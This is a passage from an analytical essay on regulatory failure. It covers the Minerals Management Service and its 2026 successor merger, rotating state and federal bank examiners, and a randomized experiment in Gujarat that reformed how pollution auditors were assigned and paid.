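Carrigan tested whether regulators in general do worse when they also have other jobs. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office graded about a thousand federal programmes, partly on whether they had achieved their goals. Carrigan turned the grades for results into a score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies. He measured goal ambiguity with a government survey that asked employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities.

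| Type of agency | Number | Average score for results | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other tasks | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The agencies that combined regulation with other tasks scored about 9 points lower than the rest, and 9.5 points lower once Carrigan allowed for their budgets and political leanings. Unclear goals explained only a little of this gap. It was still 8.2 points, or 15 per cent of the average agency's score, when he also allowed for the survey answers. The gap was 17 per cent when he compared agencies within the same department.

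These results seem to support Salazar, but Carrigan also found that within the agencies that combined regulation with other work, regulatory programmes scored about the same as the others (an average of 49.0, compared with 48.2). If these agencies had sacrificed regulation to their other work, regulation should have scored clearly lower. Carrigan suggests that the agencies may struggle partly because their tasks need a lot of coordination, which gets harder when managers separate the staff to prevent conflicts.

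The data can be interpreted in other ways. The extra tasks were not assigned at random, and governments may give several jobs to agencies whose work is already harder. One survey question is a rough measure of goal ambiguity, so unclear goals may account for more of the gap than they appear to in Carrigan's figures. The equal averages could combine some agencies that neglected regulation with others that neglected everything else. The grades also depended on goals that officials could write down and check, so they would tend to miss neglect of work that is hard to measure, which is the kind of neglect that Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

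### Accountants in Colorado and inspectors in Louisiana

The internal structure of MMS seems to weaken the case against combining revenue collection with safety regulation. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected royalties through its regional offices and did it badly. An independent commission estimated that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. Watt therefore gave revenue collection its own division within MMS, far from the scientists and engineers. In September 2008, 56 per cent of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4 per cent in Louisiana. Among engineers and investigators, 5 per cent worked in Colorado and 69 per cent in Louisiana.

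In terms of the model, γ was close to zero for most employees, because the people who inspected rigs did not collect royalties. The two divisions also had trouble sharing information. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that when companies corrected their production figures, the offshore division did not pass the corrections on to the staff who checked royalty payments. This suggests that safety staff were not working to maximise revenue.

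Carrigan also disputes the claim that MMS profited from lax regulation. The money it could keep came from rents on leases that were not yet producing oil, and Congress fixed the amount in advance. Approving a well would eventually end the rent on that lease, so the arrangement gave MMS, if anything, a slight reason to delay drilling. The money also paid for safety work. The budget of the agency's regulatory programme, which had fallen by 24 per cent between 1983 and 1997, grew by 28 per cent over the next twelve years.

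His budget figures can support the critics, though. Between 1983 and 1997 the offshore division lost 22 per cent of its staff, while the revenue division grew by 48 per cent. Congress tended to shift money towards revenue collection in years when a House committee called MMS to explain its revenue problems. Auditors can put a dollar value on missing royalties but not on weak safety oversight. Revenue collection may therefore have drawn resources away from safety because its results were easier to measure, but through the budget rather than through the inspectors' own choices. Separate agencies might not have avoided this, since both would still have depended on the Interior Department's budget.

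Carrigan also points out that Congress and its auditors spent decades criticising the agency's revenue collection but rarely criticised its offshore work. If MMS had sacrificed safety to revenue, one would expect the opposite. But auditors can find a missing royalty payment at any time, while poor inspection may go unnoticed until a well blows out. Carrigan similarly notes that the low number of spills before 2010 could have concealed serious risks. He also concedes that his evidence about ordinary staff does not rule out a conflict of interest among the agency's most senior officials, who dealt with both revenue and safety.

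### Political demand for drilling

The staff who leased the seabed worked closely with the staff who regulated drilling, as Watt had also intended. Before 1982, two agencies had shared the offshore work, and the House Appropriations Committee complained that this caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Inside MMS, a single environmental study might inform both whether to lease an area and how to regulate it. After the spill, some current and former MMS scientists told reporters that managers had routinely overruled them when they found environmental risks.

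Carrigan accepts that the duties to lease and to regulate could conflict, but he argues that politicians and the public largely determined which one took priority. His best evidence is that the emphasis of MMS's work changed in the mid-1990s, even though its basic design stayed the same from 1982 to 2010. From 1982 to 1993, the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified covered environmental and regulatory topics slightly more often than oil exploration and lease sales. From 1998 to 2009, MMS staff testified at 35 non-budget hearings, and Carrigan classified none as concerning regulation.

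Until 1996 Congress cut the regulatory programme's budget by about 2 per cent a year, and the leasing and exploration programmes' budgets by 6 to 7 per cent. After that all three budgets grew, but the regulatory budget grew most slowly. In 1995 Congress passed a law that suspended royalties on many new deep-water leases. Over the next five years the average depth of water at the Gulf's oil wells, weighted by output, increased by almost 18 feet a month, compared with less than 4 feet a month in the previous five years.

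MMS's design stayed the same, so it cannot by itself explain this change, but it can help explain why the pressure had so much effect. In its review of the 2017 book that grew out of the dissertation, the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that Carrigan attributes the pressure's effect largely to how closely MMS had its safety staff work with those who sold leases. Pressure and design probably did more damage together than either would have alone, as with the bonus and the loose voting rule in the three-reviewer panel.

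People who think that the industry captured MMS can accept most of this. Oil companies also wanted more drilling, and if their lobbying created the political demand for it, they could have captured the agency through Congress and the White House without giving inspectors any gifts. Carrigan's evidence does not rule this out, because he shows that the industry, Congress, successive presidents and much of the public all wanted more domestic oil, which makes it hard to tell who persuaded whom. But such broad agreement also weakens any claim that companies overcame public opposition.

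According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, Carrigan doubted in 2011 that separating revenue collection from regulation would do much to prevent another spill. Alyson Flournoy and colleagues at the Center for Progressive Reform thought Salazar's reforms did not go far enough. They wanted to divide the agency's tasks more finely and move revenue collection out of the Interior Department.

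### The split and the 2026 merger

Salazar replaced MMS with three bodies. The revenue division was already largely separate, so it was easy to turn it into the Office of Natural Resources Revenue, which began work in October 2010. The leasing and safety staff were so closely connected that dividing them took another year. In October 2011 they became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which sold leases and reviewed environmental effects, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulated drilling.

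The split is a real but imperfect test of redesign, because the Interior Department also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers, required safety management systems and expanded its inspection capacity. Any improvement could have come from these changes. The absence of another disaster would not show that regulation had improved, either. MMS existed for 28 years before the Deepwater Horizon spill. If a regulator no better than MMS had one such disaster every 28 years on average, it would still have about a 59 per cent chance of going 15 years without one.

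Routine work is a better guide to the safety bureau's performance, and its record on preparing for spills is poor. Federal auditors reported in GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) that the bureau's regulations on companies' spill response plans still dated from 1997. The bureau began trying to update them soon after its creation in 2011, but as of May 2026 a proposed rule that would include lessons from the Deepwater Horizon spill was stalled within the Interior Department. The bureau had also met its target for one important type of unannounced spill exercise only once in seven years, and its oversight activities had declined since 2019. Its officials cited fewer staff, different priorities and fewer plans to check.

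GAO was examining readiness to respond to spills rather than prevention of blowouts, but its findings fit Carrigan's argument that much depends on forces outside the agency. Although the bureau no longer sold leases, it still needed the department's approval for its rules and money for its staff.

The split between leasing and safety has ended. On 3 April 2026 the Interior Department announced plans to reunite the two bureaus, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration on 10 July. Revenue collection remains separate. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, justifies the merger by citing duplicated management, the burden of coordinating two bureaus and the administration's "energy dominance"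 priorities. It attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to operational failures by companies rather than to the organisation of MMS. Companies may well have caused the blowout, but that doesn't show that MMS was well designed, because a safety regulator's job is to catch such failures.

Carrigan found little sign that revenue collection had weakened safety regulation, and more potential for harm where leasing and safety staff worked together under pressure to drill. That pressure is strong again in 2026. If he is right, the merger removed the more important separation, between leasing and safety, and kept the less important one, between revenue collection and safety. His work also gives the merger some support, because the divided system before 1982 had serious coordination problems. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the cycle he identified, in which governments combine tasks to improve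 coordination, split them after a failure and may later combine them again.

Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger reversed a key reform, and people who had investigated offshore regulation at the time of the spill warned that it could weaken oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In late August, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was leaving for the oilfield services company. His departure shows his successors what kind of job may be available to them, though it does not by itself show that he favoured the industry in office. By November the agency had completed its first lease sale for seabed mining (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre*).

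No one has yet decided how closely the leasing and safety staff will work together. Burgum's order gives the agency's director nine months to settle its structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement. The director could keep inspectors and leasing staff apart inside one agency, much as Watt did with inspectors and accountants.

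## US bank examiners who take turns at the same bank

At most state-chartered banks in the US, a state agency and a federal agency take turns as examiner and apply the same rules, so researchers can compare how two oversight bodies treat the same bank. This is closer to an experiment than the history of the Minerals Management Service, which is consistent with several explanations because nobody can observe how a different regulator would have treated the rigs it oversaw.

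### How the rotation works

An American commercial bank can get its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. A state banking department and a federal agency both supervise each state-chartered bank. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve (the Fed) if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

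Each full examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners call it CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can meet withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk. A 1 or 2 means few concerns, and a 3, 4 or 5 means moderate to extreme ones. Banks want good ratings because a bad one can raise the price of their deposit insurance and block a merger or a new branch.

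Comparing regulators' average ratings would be misleading, because a bank can change its regulator by changing its charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a new regulator after its previous ones had begun to scrutinise its property appraisals and criticise one type of loan it made. If a lenient regulator attracts weak banks this way, its average rating could look harsh.

The rotation removes this problem. The Riegle Act of 1994 aimed to reduce paperwork by letting a state examination replace every second federal one. The two agencies now alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to study 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010, comparing each bank only with itself. Because the schedule is fixed, a bank in trouble cannot choose the more lenient examiner, and neither agency should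 regularly examine banks at worse times than the other. Banks that started with different agencies were also similar at the outset. Among those overseen by both the FDIC and a state, the average rating was 1.54 for banks that began 1996 under the FDIC and 1.55 for banks that began under the state.

The rotation applies only to banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, and most of these are small. The study therefore shows how examiners treat fairly healthy local banks that may be starting to weaken, and is less informative about the very large banks that nearly collapsed in 2008.

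### Stricter federal examiners

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Agarwal and colleagues say in summary that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The ratio was about 1.6 for all downgrades, 2.2 for downgrades to 3 or worse, and 2.7 at the banks that the Fed shared with the states. On average, federal ratings were 0.095 points worse than state ratings of the same bank. That is equivalent to federal examiners rating about one bank in ten a full point worse and the rest the same.

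The gap was widest for management, at 0.119 points, and narrowest for liquidity, at 0.057. Examiners have more discretion in judging managers than in judging whether a bank holds enough cash, so the agencies seem to differ mainly in how they use their judgement. State examiners also partly reversed federal decisions. The average rating worsened by 0.07 points after a first federal examination and improved by 0.05 at the state examination that followed.

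During federal turns, banks reported slightly more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, and some of these changes began up to six months before the federal examiners arrived. If banks were preparing their books for the stricter examiner, the true gap in strictness between the agencies is wider than the gap in their ratings.

State regulators disputed the study. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, replied to an early version that state and federal staff share information, often take part in each other's examinations and usually agree on a rating before issuing it. Such coordination is a good reason to doubt that the two sets of ratings are independent, but it should shrink the gap between them, so it doesn't explain the gap. California's banking commissioner objected that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. Amit Seru, a co-author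 of the study, answered that over 15 years such changes should not keep going in the same direction (both reported in Rehm, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*).

CSBS also objected that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. This objection is stronger, because the rotation shows only that the agencies differ. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the banks. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40 per cent wider in states whose rate of bank failures was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher. A bank was also 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank", meaning one rated 4 or 5, if the gap between its past federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger.

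These figures suggest that lenient examiners delayed action that banks needed, but the paper acknowledges that it can't establish causation here. A weak local economy could make banks fail and also make state examiners lenient, which would link the two even if leniency did no harm. Problem-bank status is also a weaker measure than failure, because examiners assign it.

The introduction of the rotation is a rough test of how redesigning supervision affects its results. Before it, both agencies oversaw a state-chartered bank in every cycle. Afterwards, each bank faced a federal examiner only half the time. The rotating banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points relative to similar banks whose supervision had not changed. A reform meant to reduce paperwork therefore seems to have unintentionally made supervision more lenient.

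### Local economies, scarce resources and self-interest

Switching from a state to a federal examiner changes the people, their training, their employer's funding and the territory they answer for all at once, so the rotation can't show which of these matters. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues compared states and looked for conditions under which the gap widened. They considered three possible causes, "control", "confusion" and "corruption", and took these names from the economist Andrei Shleifer.

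"Control" here means that state regulators go easy on banks to protect the local economy. If so, they should be most lenient when jobs are scarce, and they were. The gap between state and federal regulators was around 50 per cent wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 per cent wider when house-price growth was one standard deviation lower. This pattern also counts against the idea that the agencies had an efficient routine of quick state checks and thorough federal ones, because such a routine should not become more lenient when banks need the most scrutiny.

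"Confusion" means that state examiners miss problems because they lack skill or resources. The evidence for this is weaker. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 10 per cent narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training. It was also narrower in states with more experienced examiners, but both results were only marginally significant. The number of examiners per bank and the budget per dollar of bank assets made no detectable difference.

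"Corruption" here includes self-interest, such as the hope of a job at a bank. Agarwal and colleagues found no link between a state's leniency and its record of corruption convictions, the strength of its integrity laws or the quality of its institutions. To test for a revolving door, they used online career profiles to measure what share of each state's examiners later worked in finance. States that sent more examiners into finance were stricter, and the gap between their ratings and federal ratings was about a quarter narrower. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, those states should have been more lenient.

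The career result is hard to interpret because Agarwal and colleagues also use it as evidence for confusion. They reason that banks hire good examiners, so a state whose examiners rarely move to banks probably has worse ones. That is plausible, but individual examiners could still have favoured a future employer without this showing in a state average. State and local spending per person also complicates the case against corruption. Some economists associate it with conditions that encourage corruption, and it was linked to leniency about as strongly as unemployment was. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this link shows capture, and high spending could mean many other things.

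### Why the capture explanation disappeared

In the study's first version, *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) came to a different conclusion, suggesting that regulatory capture could explain part of the gap. Most state banking departments get their funding from fees that rise with a bank's size, while the Fed and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. A state department would therefore lose a lot of fee income if a large bank switched to another charter, and state examiners were especially lenient with large banks. Seru told Rehm at the time that this evidence was not conclusive, and CSBS called the suggestion of capture insulting and unsupported.

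In 2013 the paper still reported the finding about large banks, but no longer presented it as evidence of capture in particular. Large banks pay higher fees, but they also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so all three explanations predict leniency towards them. The paper also included new tests of unemployment, corruption and later careers, which pointed towards the local economy. The published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), attributes the gap to local economic conditions and, to some extent, resources, and reports no support for self-interest.

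The result for examiner experience reversed between the 2012 and 2013 versions of the paper. In 2012, states with more experienced examiners looked more lenient, and the paper suggested that long-serving staff might have closer ties to banks or better prospects of a job there. In 2013, those states looked stricter, and the paper treated experience as a sign of skill. The 2013 version doesn't explain the reversal. The earlier analysis only split the states at the median, while the later one used the actual percentages and considered several factors together. Both results were only marginally significant, so it seems safest to draw no conclusion about the effect of experience.

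### Evidence on the revolving door

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied the careers of current and former employees of banking regulators to compare two theories of why regulators move to banks. They collected 35,604 profiles from a professional networking site and had 34,064 after removing duplicates.

Under the "quid pro quo" theory, banks reward leniency with jobs, so fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when enforcement is severe. Under the "regulatory schooling" theory, regulators benefit from strict or complicated rules because banks will later pay to hire people who understand them. More people should therefore join regulatory agencies to learn the rules when enforcement is heavy, and more regulators should leave to use that knowledge in private-sector jobs.

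Lucca and colleagues measured enforcement by counting severe actions, such as orders to stop a practice or the withdrawal of deposit insurance. When these were more common, more people joined the regulators and slightly more left for the private sector. The effect on joining was about six times as large as the effect on leaving. This fits the schooling theory better than the quid pro quo theory. But agencies also need more staff when local banks are in trouble, which could explain most of the hiring without either theory. About 60 per cent of the profiles came from the Fed, many of whose employees never examine a bank. Lucca and colleagues call the test somewhat naive and say it can't rule out distortions on a smaller scale.

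Even if the schooling theory is right, the revolving door would still give officials an incentive to make rules needlessly complicated. A study that tested only for leniency would miss this.

Studies of individual officials outside banking have found the leniency that the banking studies did not. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) followed the careers of US state insurance commissioners. The 38 per cent who worked in the insurance industry after leaving office had been more lenient about whether insurers had enough money to pay claims. During the 2008 crisis, insurers in those commissioners' states overstated their financial strength by up to 10 per cent. *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted considerably more patents to the firms that later hired them.

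The findings can all be true. An insurance commissioner has wide personal discretion, whereas a team of examiners rates a bank and another agency checks it at the next examination. The insurance and patent studies could also link individual officials' decisions to their later jobs, which a comparison of state averages can't do. But the officials' motives remain uncertain. Commissioners who later joined the industry may have sympathised with it all along, and according to an article from Chicago Booth, the patent data alone can't show that examiners were hoping for a job. A payoff test would help. If a state banned its commissioners from industry jobs and sitting commissioners became stricter, the prospect of those jobs had probably been influencing them.

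FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs* describes a three-year pilot programme that requires departing examiners to give information about their future jobs. The FDIC said that neither it nor federal auditors had found evidence of capture in a four-year review.

### Concern for local jobs

The leading explanation for the gap is hard to classify as structural or incentive-based. A state examiner who spares a struggling bank to save local jobs has a motive, which makes the failure look incentive-based. But the examiner may gain nothing personally, and protecting the state's residents is a reasonable goal for a state official.

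Honest officials responsible for different territories can reach different decisions about the same bank, as some invented figures show. Suppose that closing a weak bank today would cost its state $5 million in lost work and the national deposit insurance fund $10 million. If the regulator waits a year, there is a 40 per cent chance that the bank recovers and nobody loses anything. Otherwise it fails, costing the state the same $5 million and the fund $30 million. Waiting reduces the state's expected loss from $5 million to $3 million but raises the whole country's from $15 million to $21 million. An official who counts only the state's losses should therefore wait, while one who counts everyone's should close the bank now.

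If unemployment is high and the lost work would cost the state $10 million, the state gains twice as much from waiting. Closing the bank is still better for the country, because it costs $20 million, while waiting costs an expected $24 million. A recession therefore gives the state official a stronger reason to wait, even though neither official is greedy or careless. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that state examiners were most lenient when unemployment was high.

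This is a structural explanation by the definitions used here, because the failure comes from the territory the law assigns to the official and would occur even if the official gained nothing from it. The calculation would stay the same if examiners were paid more, banned from bank jobs, or replaced with other people who cared about the same state, but it would change if a national body had more control over the decision. Agarwal and colleagues recommend something similar for Europe, with "tripwires" that let a more distant regulator step in, especially in hard times and at large banks.

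A national regulator has a territory too, and may protect a bank whose failure would hurt the whole country. CSBS cites the minutes of an FDIC meeting in November 2008, when the federal regulator of Citigroup's national banks was close to having to shut them for lack of funds but rated the group's liquidity no worse than 3. The regulator's head explained that the rating took into account the rescue about to be approved at the meeting. This is a single case, and CSBS had an interest in making federal regulators look bad, but the case fits the same reasoning.

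It is also debatable whether sparing a local bank is a failure. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the best number of problem banks is above zero, because an economy needs some risk-taking. Yet they found no sign that banks lent less during federal turns, which weakens the argument that leniency sustains lending. An examiner who hides a bank's condition to save jobs also deprives other officials of the information they need to weigh those jobs against the risk.

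The structural explanation fits the bank evidence best, but incentives could produce the same pattern. A governor might punish a banking commissioner for closing a bank during a recession, so a lenient commissioner would be protecting their own career as well as the state. In one analysis, regulators were more lenient where the legislature controlled their budget, which hints at political pressure, but the link disappeared once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for other factors. A clearer test would compare commissioners whom a governor can dismiss with those who have secure terms, in states with equally high unemployment.

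## Pollution auditors in Gujarat who were chosen and paid by the plants

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Unlike the bank studies, which could only observe examiners' incentives, the experiment changed pollution auditors' incentives by making their income independent of the plants they audited, at plants chosen at random. It comes closer than any other case here to a controlled test of the effect of payoffs.

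### How the old system worked

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The Gujarat High Court responded by creating India's first system of third-party environmental audits. (3ie pays for evaluations of development programmes, including this audit system.) The state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had too few staff to inspect all of the roughly 20,000 plants it oversaw, so from 1996 plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

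The system had formal safeguards, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants that disclosed their fees under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the board's review of them was mostly a formality.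 Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow them up.

This way of paying for oversight is common. Companies hire their own financial auditors, bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies, and the question of who pays also arises for evaluators of AI models. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. That suggests payment matters, but two agencies can differ in many other ways, which an experiment can rule out.

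### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that the researchers judged to need a private audit. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
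2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

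Auditors knew that back-checks could happen. In the first year there was no stated penalty for doing badly in one, although they may have expected to lose their place in the scheme.

Late in the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

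### False reports of compliance

The clearest example is soot and other particles from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, a range that is legal but not suspiciously low, while only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range.

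The back-checks did not show the bunching below the limit that appeared in the auditors' reports. The bunching therefore can't be explained by plants cleaning up just enough to comply, or by a captured government setting the limit at a level most plants already met. Either would have produced the same bunching in the back-checks.

A lack of money, which is a structural explanation, could explain why auditors skipped readings, but not why the numbers they made up nearly always showed the plant complying with the law. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to document a very low one properly.

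The table compares the two systems. All but the first two rows cover eight air and water pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check soot readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' readings just below the limit, compared with back-checks | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Excess of auditors' readings within the limit, compared with back-checks | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
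| Average under-reporting of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditors evidently still understated pollution, since soot readings just below the limit remained much more common in audits than in back-checks. Between 26 and 36 per cent of plants in each group submitted no audit report in a given year, so the plants that did report could have been unusual. The results on compliance changed little when the researchers adjusted for this.

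### The same firms under both systems

Audit firms with spare capacity could work under both the old and new systems. Nine of the 42 firms did so in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second. This overlap matters because the table would be weak evidence about incentives if honest firms had joined the new system and dishonest ones had stayed with the old.

Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings at plants under the new system with the same firm's readings at plants under the old one. Readings under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The gap was 15 points when they compared readings across all firms instead of within each firm. Auditors who filed false reports for plants that had hired them could therefore report more honestly at other plants in the same year. This is strong evidence against a bad-actor explanation, because the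 reports improved without anyone removing the firms that had been falsifying them.

The comparison holds the firm constant, but a firm could employ several teams and may have sent its more careful staff to the plants where it expected back-checks. The within-firm result is also less certain when the researchers measure accuracy directly, by subtracting the back-check reading from the auditor's. On this measure, the new system reduced under-reporting by about 0.15 standard deviations, but there were so few back-checks that a difference this large could fairly easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.12).

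Some management scholars had argued that auditors deeply involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, which resembles Kwak's idea of cultural capture. If sympathy for industry in general had caused the false reports, an audit firm would probably have shown it at every plant it audited. Sympathy for particular clients is harder to rule out, because random assignment also separated auditors from plants they knew.

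### When honest reporting pays

A simple inequality, offered here as an illustration, shows how the reforms could work together. An auditor who cares only about money reports truthfully when

$$q \times F + B > L$$

Here q is the chance that someone catches a false report, F is the penalty, B is the bonus for accuracy, and L is the business the auditor loses by displeasing the client. In the example below, L also includes any bribe the auditor turns down. The 20 per cent chance of a back-check and the 17,500-rupee gap between the highest and lowest pay rates come from the experiment, and the other numbers are invented.

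| | q | F (rupees) | B (rupees) | q × F + B | L (rupees) | Truth pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 2% | 150,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 50,000 | No |
| Add random assignment and central payment | 2% | 150,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 20,000 | No |
| Add back-checks | 20% | 150,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Add the bonus | 20% | 150,000 | 17,500 | 47,500 | 20,000 | Yes |

Random assignment and central payment reduce L because the plant can no longer dismiss the auditor or withhold the fee, but L stays above zero because the plant can still offer a bribe. Back-checks raise q, and the bonus raises B. If the plant still chose and paid its auditor, back-checks and the bonus would fall just short in this example (47,500 against 50,000). Duflo and colleagues similarly argue that the parts of the reform reinforce one another. Back-checks alone, for instance, would leave auditors a reason to build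 a reputation for leniency.

The flat fee does not appear in the inequality because the auditor receives it either way. A generous fee can still raise F, since an auditor who is struck off then loses more future income. The inequality also omits the cost of taking the readings, which Duflo and colleagues estimate at 26,000 rupees per plant. An auditor who invents the readings saves that money, so it belongs on the right-hand side with L. With it included, back-checks alone would no longer be enough (30,000 against 46,000), and adding the bonus would bring the left-hand side only just above the right.

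The experiment tested the reforms as a bundle because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the mix of participating firms also changed that year. Back-checks may also have helped. Audit firms that had recently had one became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

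The experiment introduced random assignment and back-checks, which are new procedures, so it did not test the effect of incentives alone. But the back-check readings did not replace the auditors' figures in the reports, so the procedures seem to have improved the reports mainly by changing what auditors could gain or lose.

### Emissions and extra inspections

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Plants under the new system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28 per cent reduction. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

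The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. Fewer than 10 per cent of the board's responses were severe (a warning of closure or an order to cut off the plant's utilities) when an inspection found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70 per cent when it found pollution above ten times the limit. The average effect is sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the same plants had broken the limits before. They tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300.

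During the same period, the team tested a more obvious remedy for an understaffed regulator, which was to inspect plants more often. The experiment covered 960 plants, including those in the audit study, and the team doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen half of them (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* and its supplement).

An early report to the funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), reports that recently retired board staff raised inspections from about two to four a year. The board cited more plants for violations and threatened more with closure, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 2018 paper found that compliance rose only slightly.

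The reasoning about q and F also applies to a plant deciding whether to run its pollution controls. Doubling the chance of detection achieves little when the penalty is close to zero, as it usually was for moderate violations. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* compares the policy to deterring speeding by impounding the cars of one in a hundred speeders.

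The board also had some idea beforehand of which plants were worst. It inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so most went to plants the board was unlikely to punish. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random assignment was useful for audits because it stopped plants from choosing their auditors, but random inspections made no use of what the board knew about the plants.

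A shortage of inspections therefore wasn't the main reason for the pollution, although the board's information was still poor. It is less certain that the audit reform reduced pollution more than extra inspections did. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the audit reform's effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, so the true effect could be as small as the estimate for extra inspections. The evidence that the new incentives changed auditors' reports is much stronger than the evidence that they changed plants' emissions.

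### Adopting the reform

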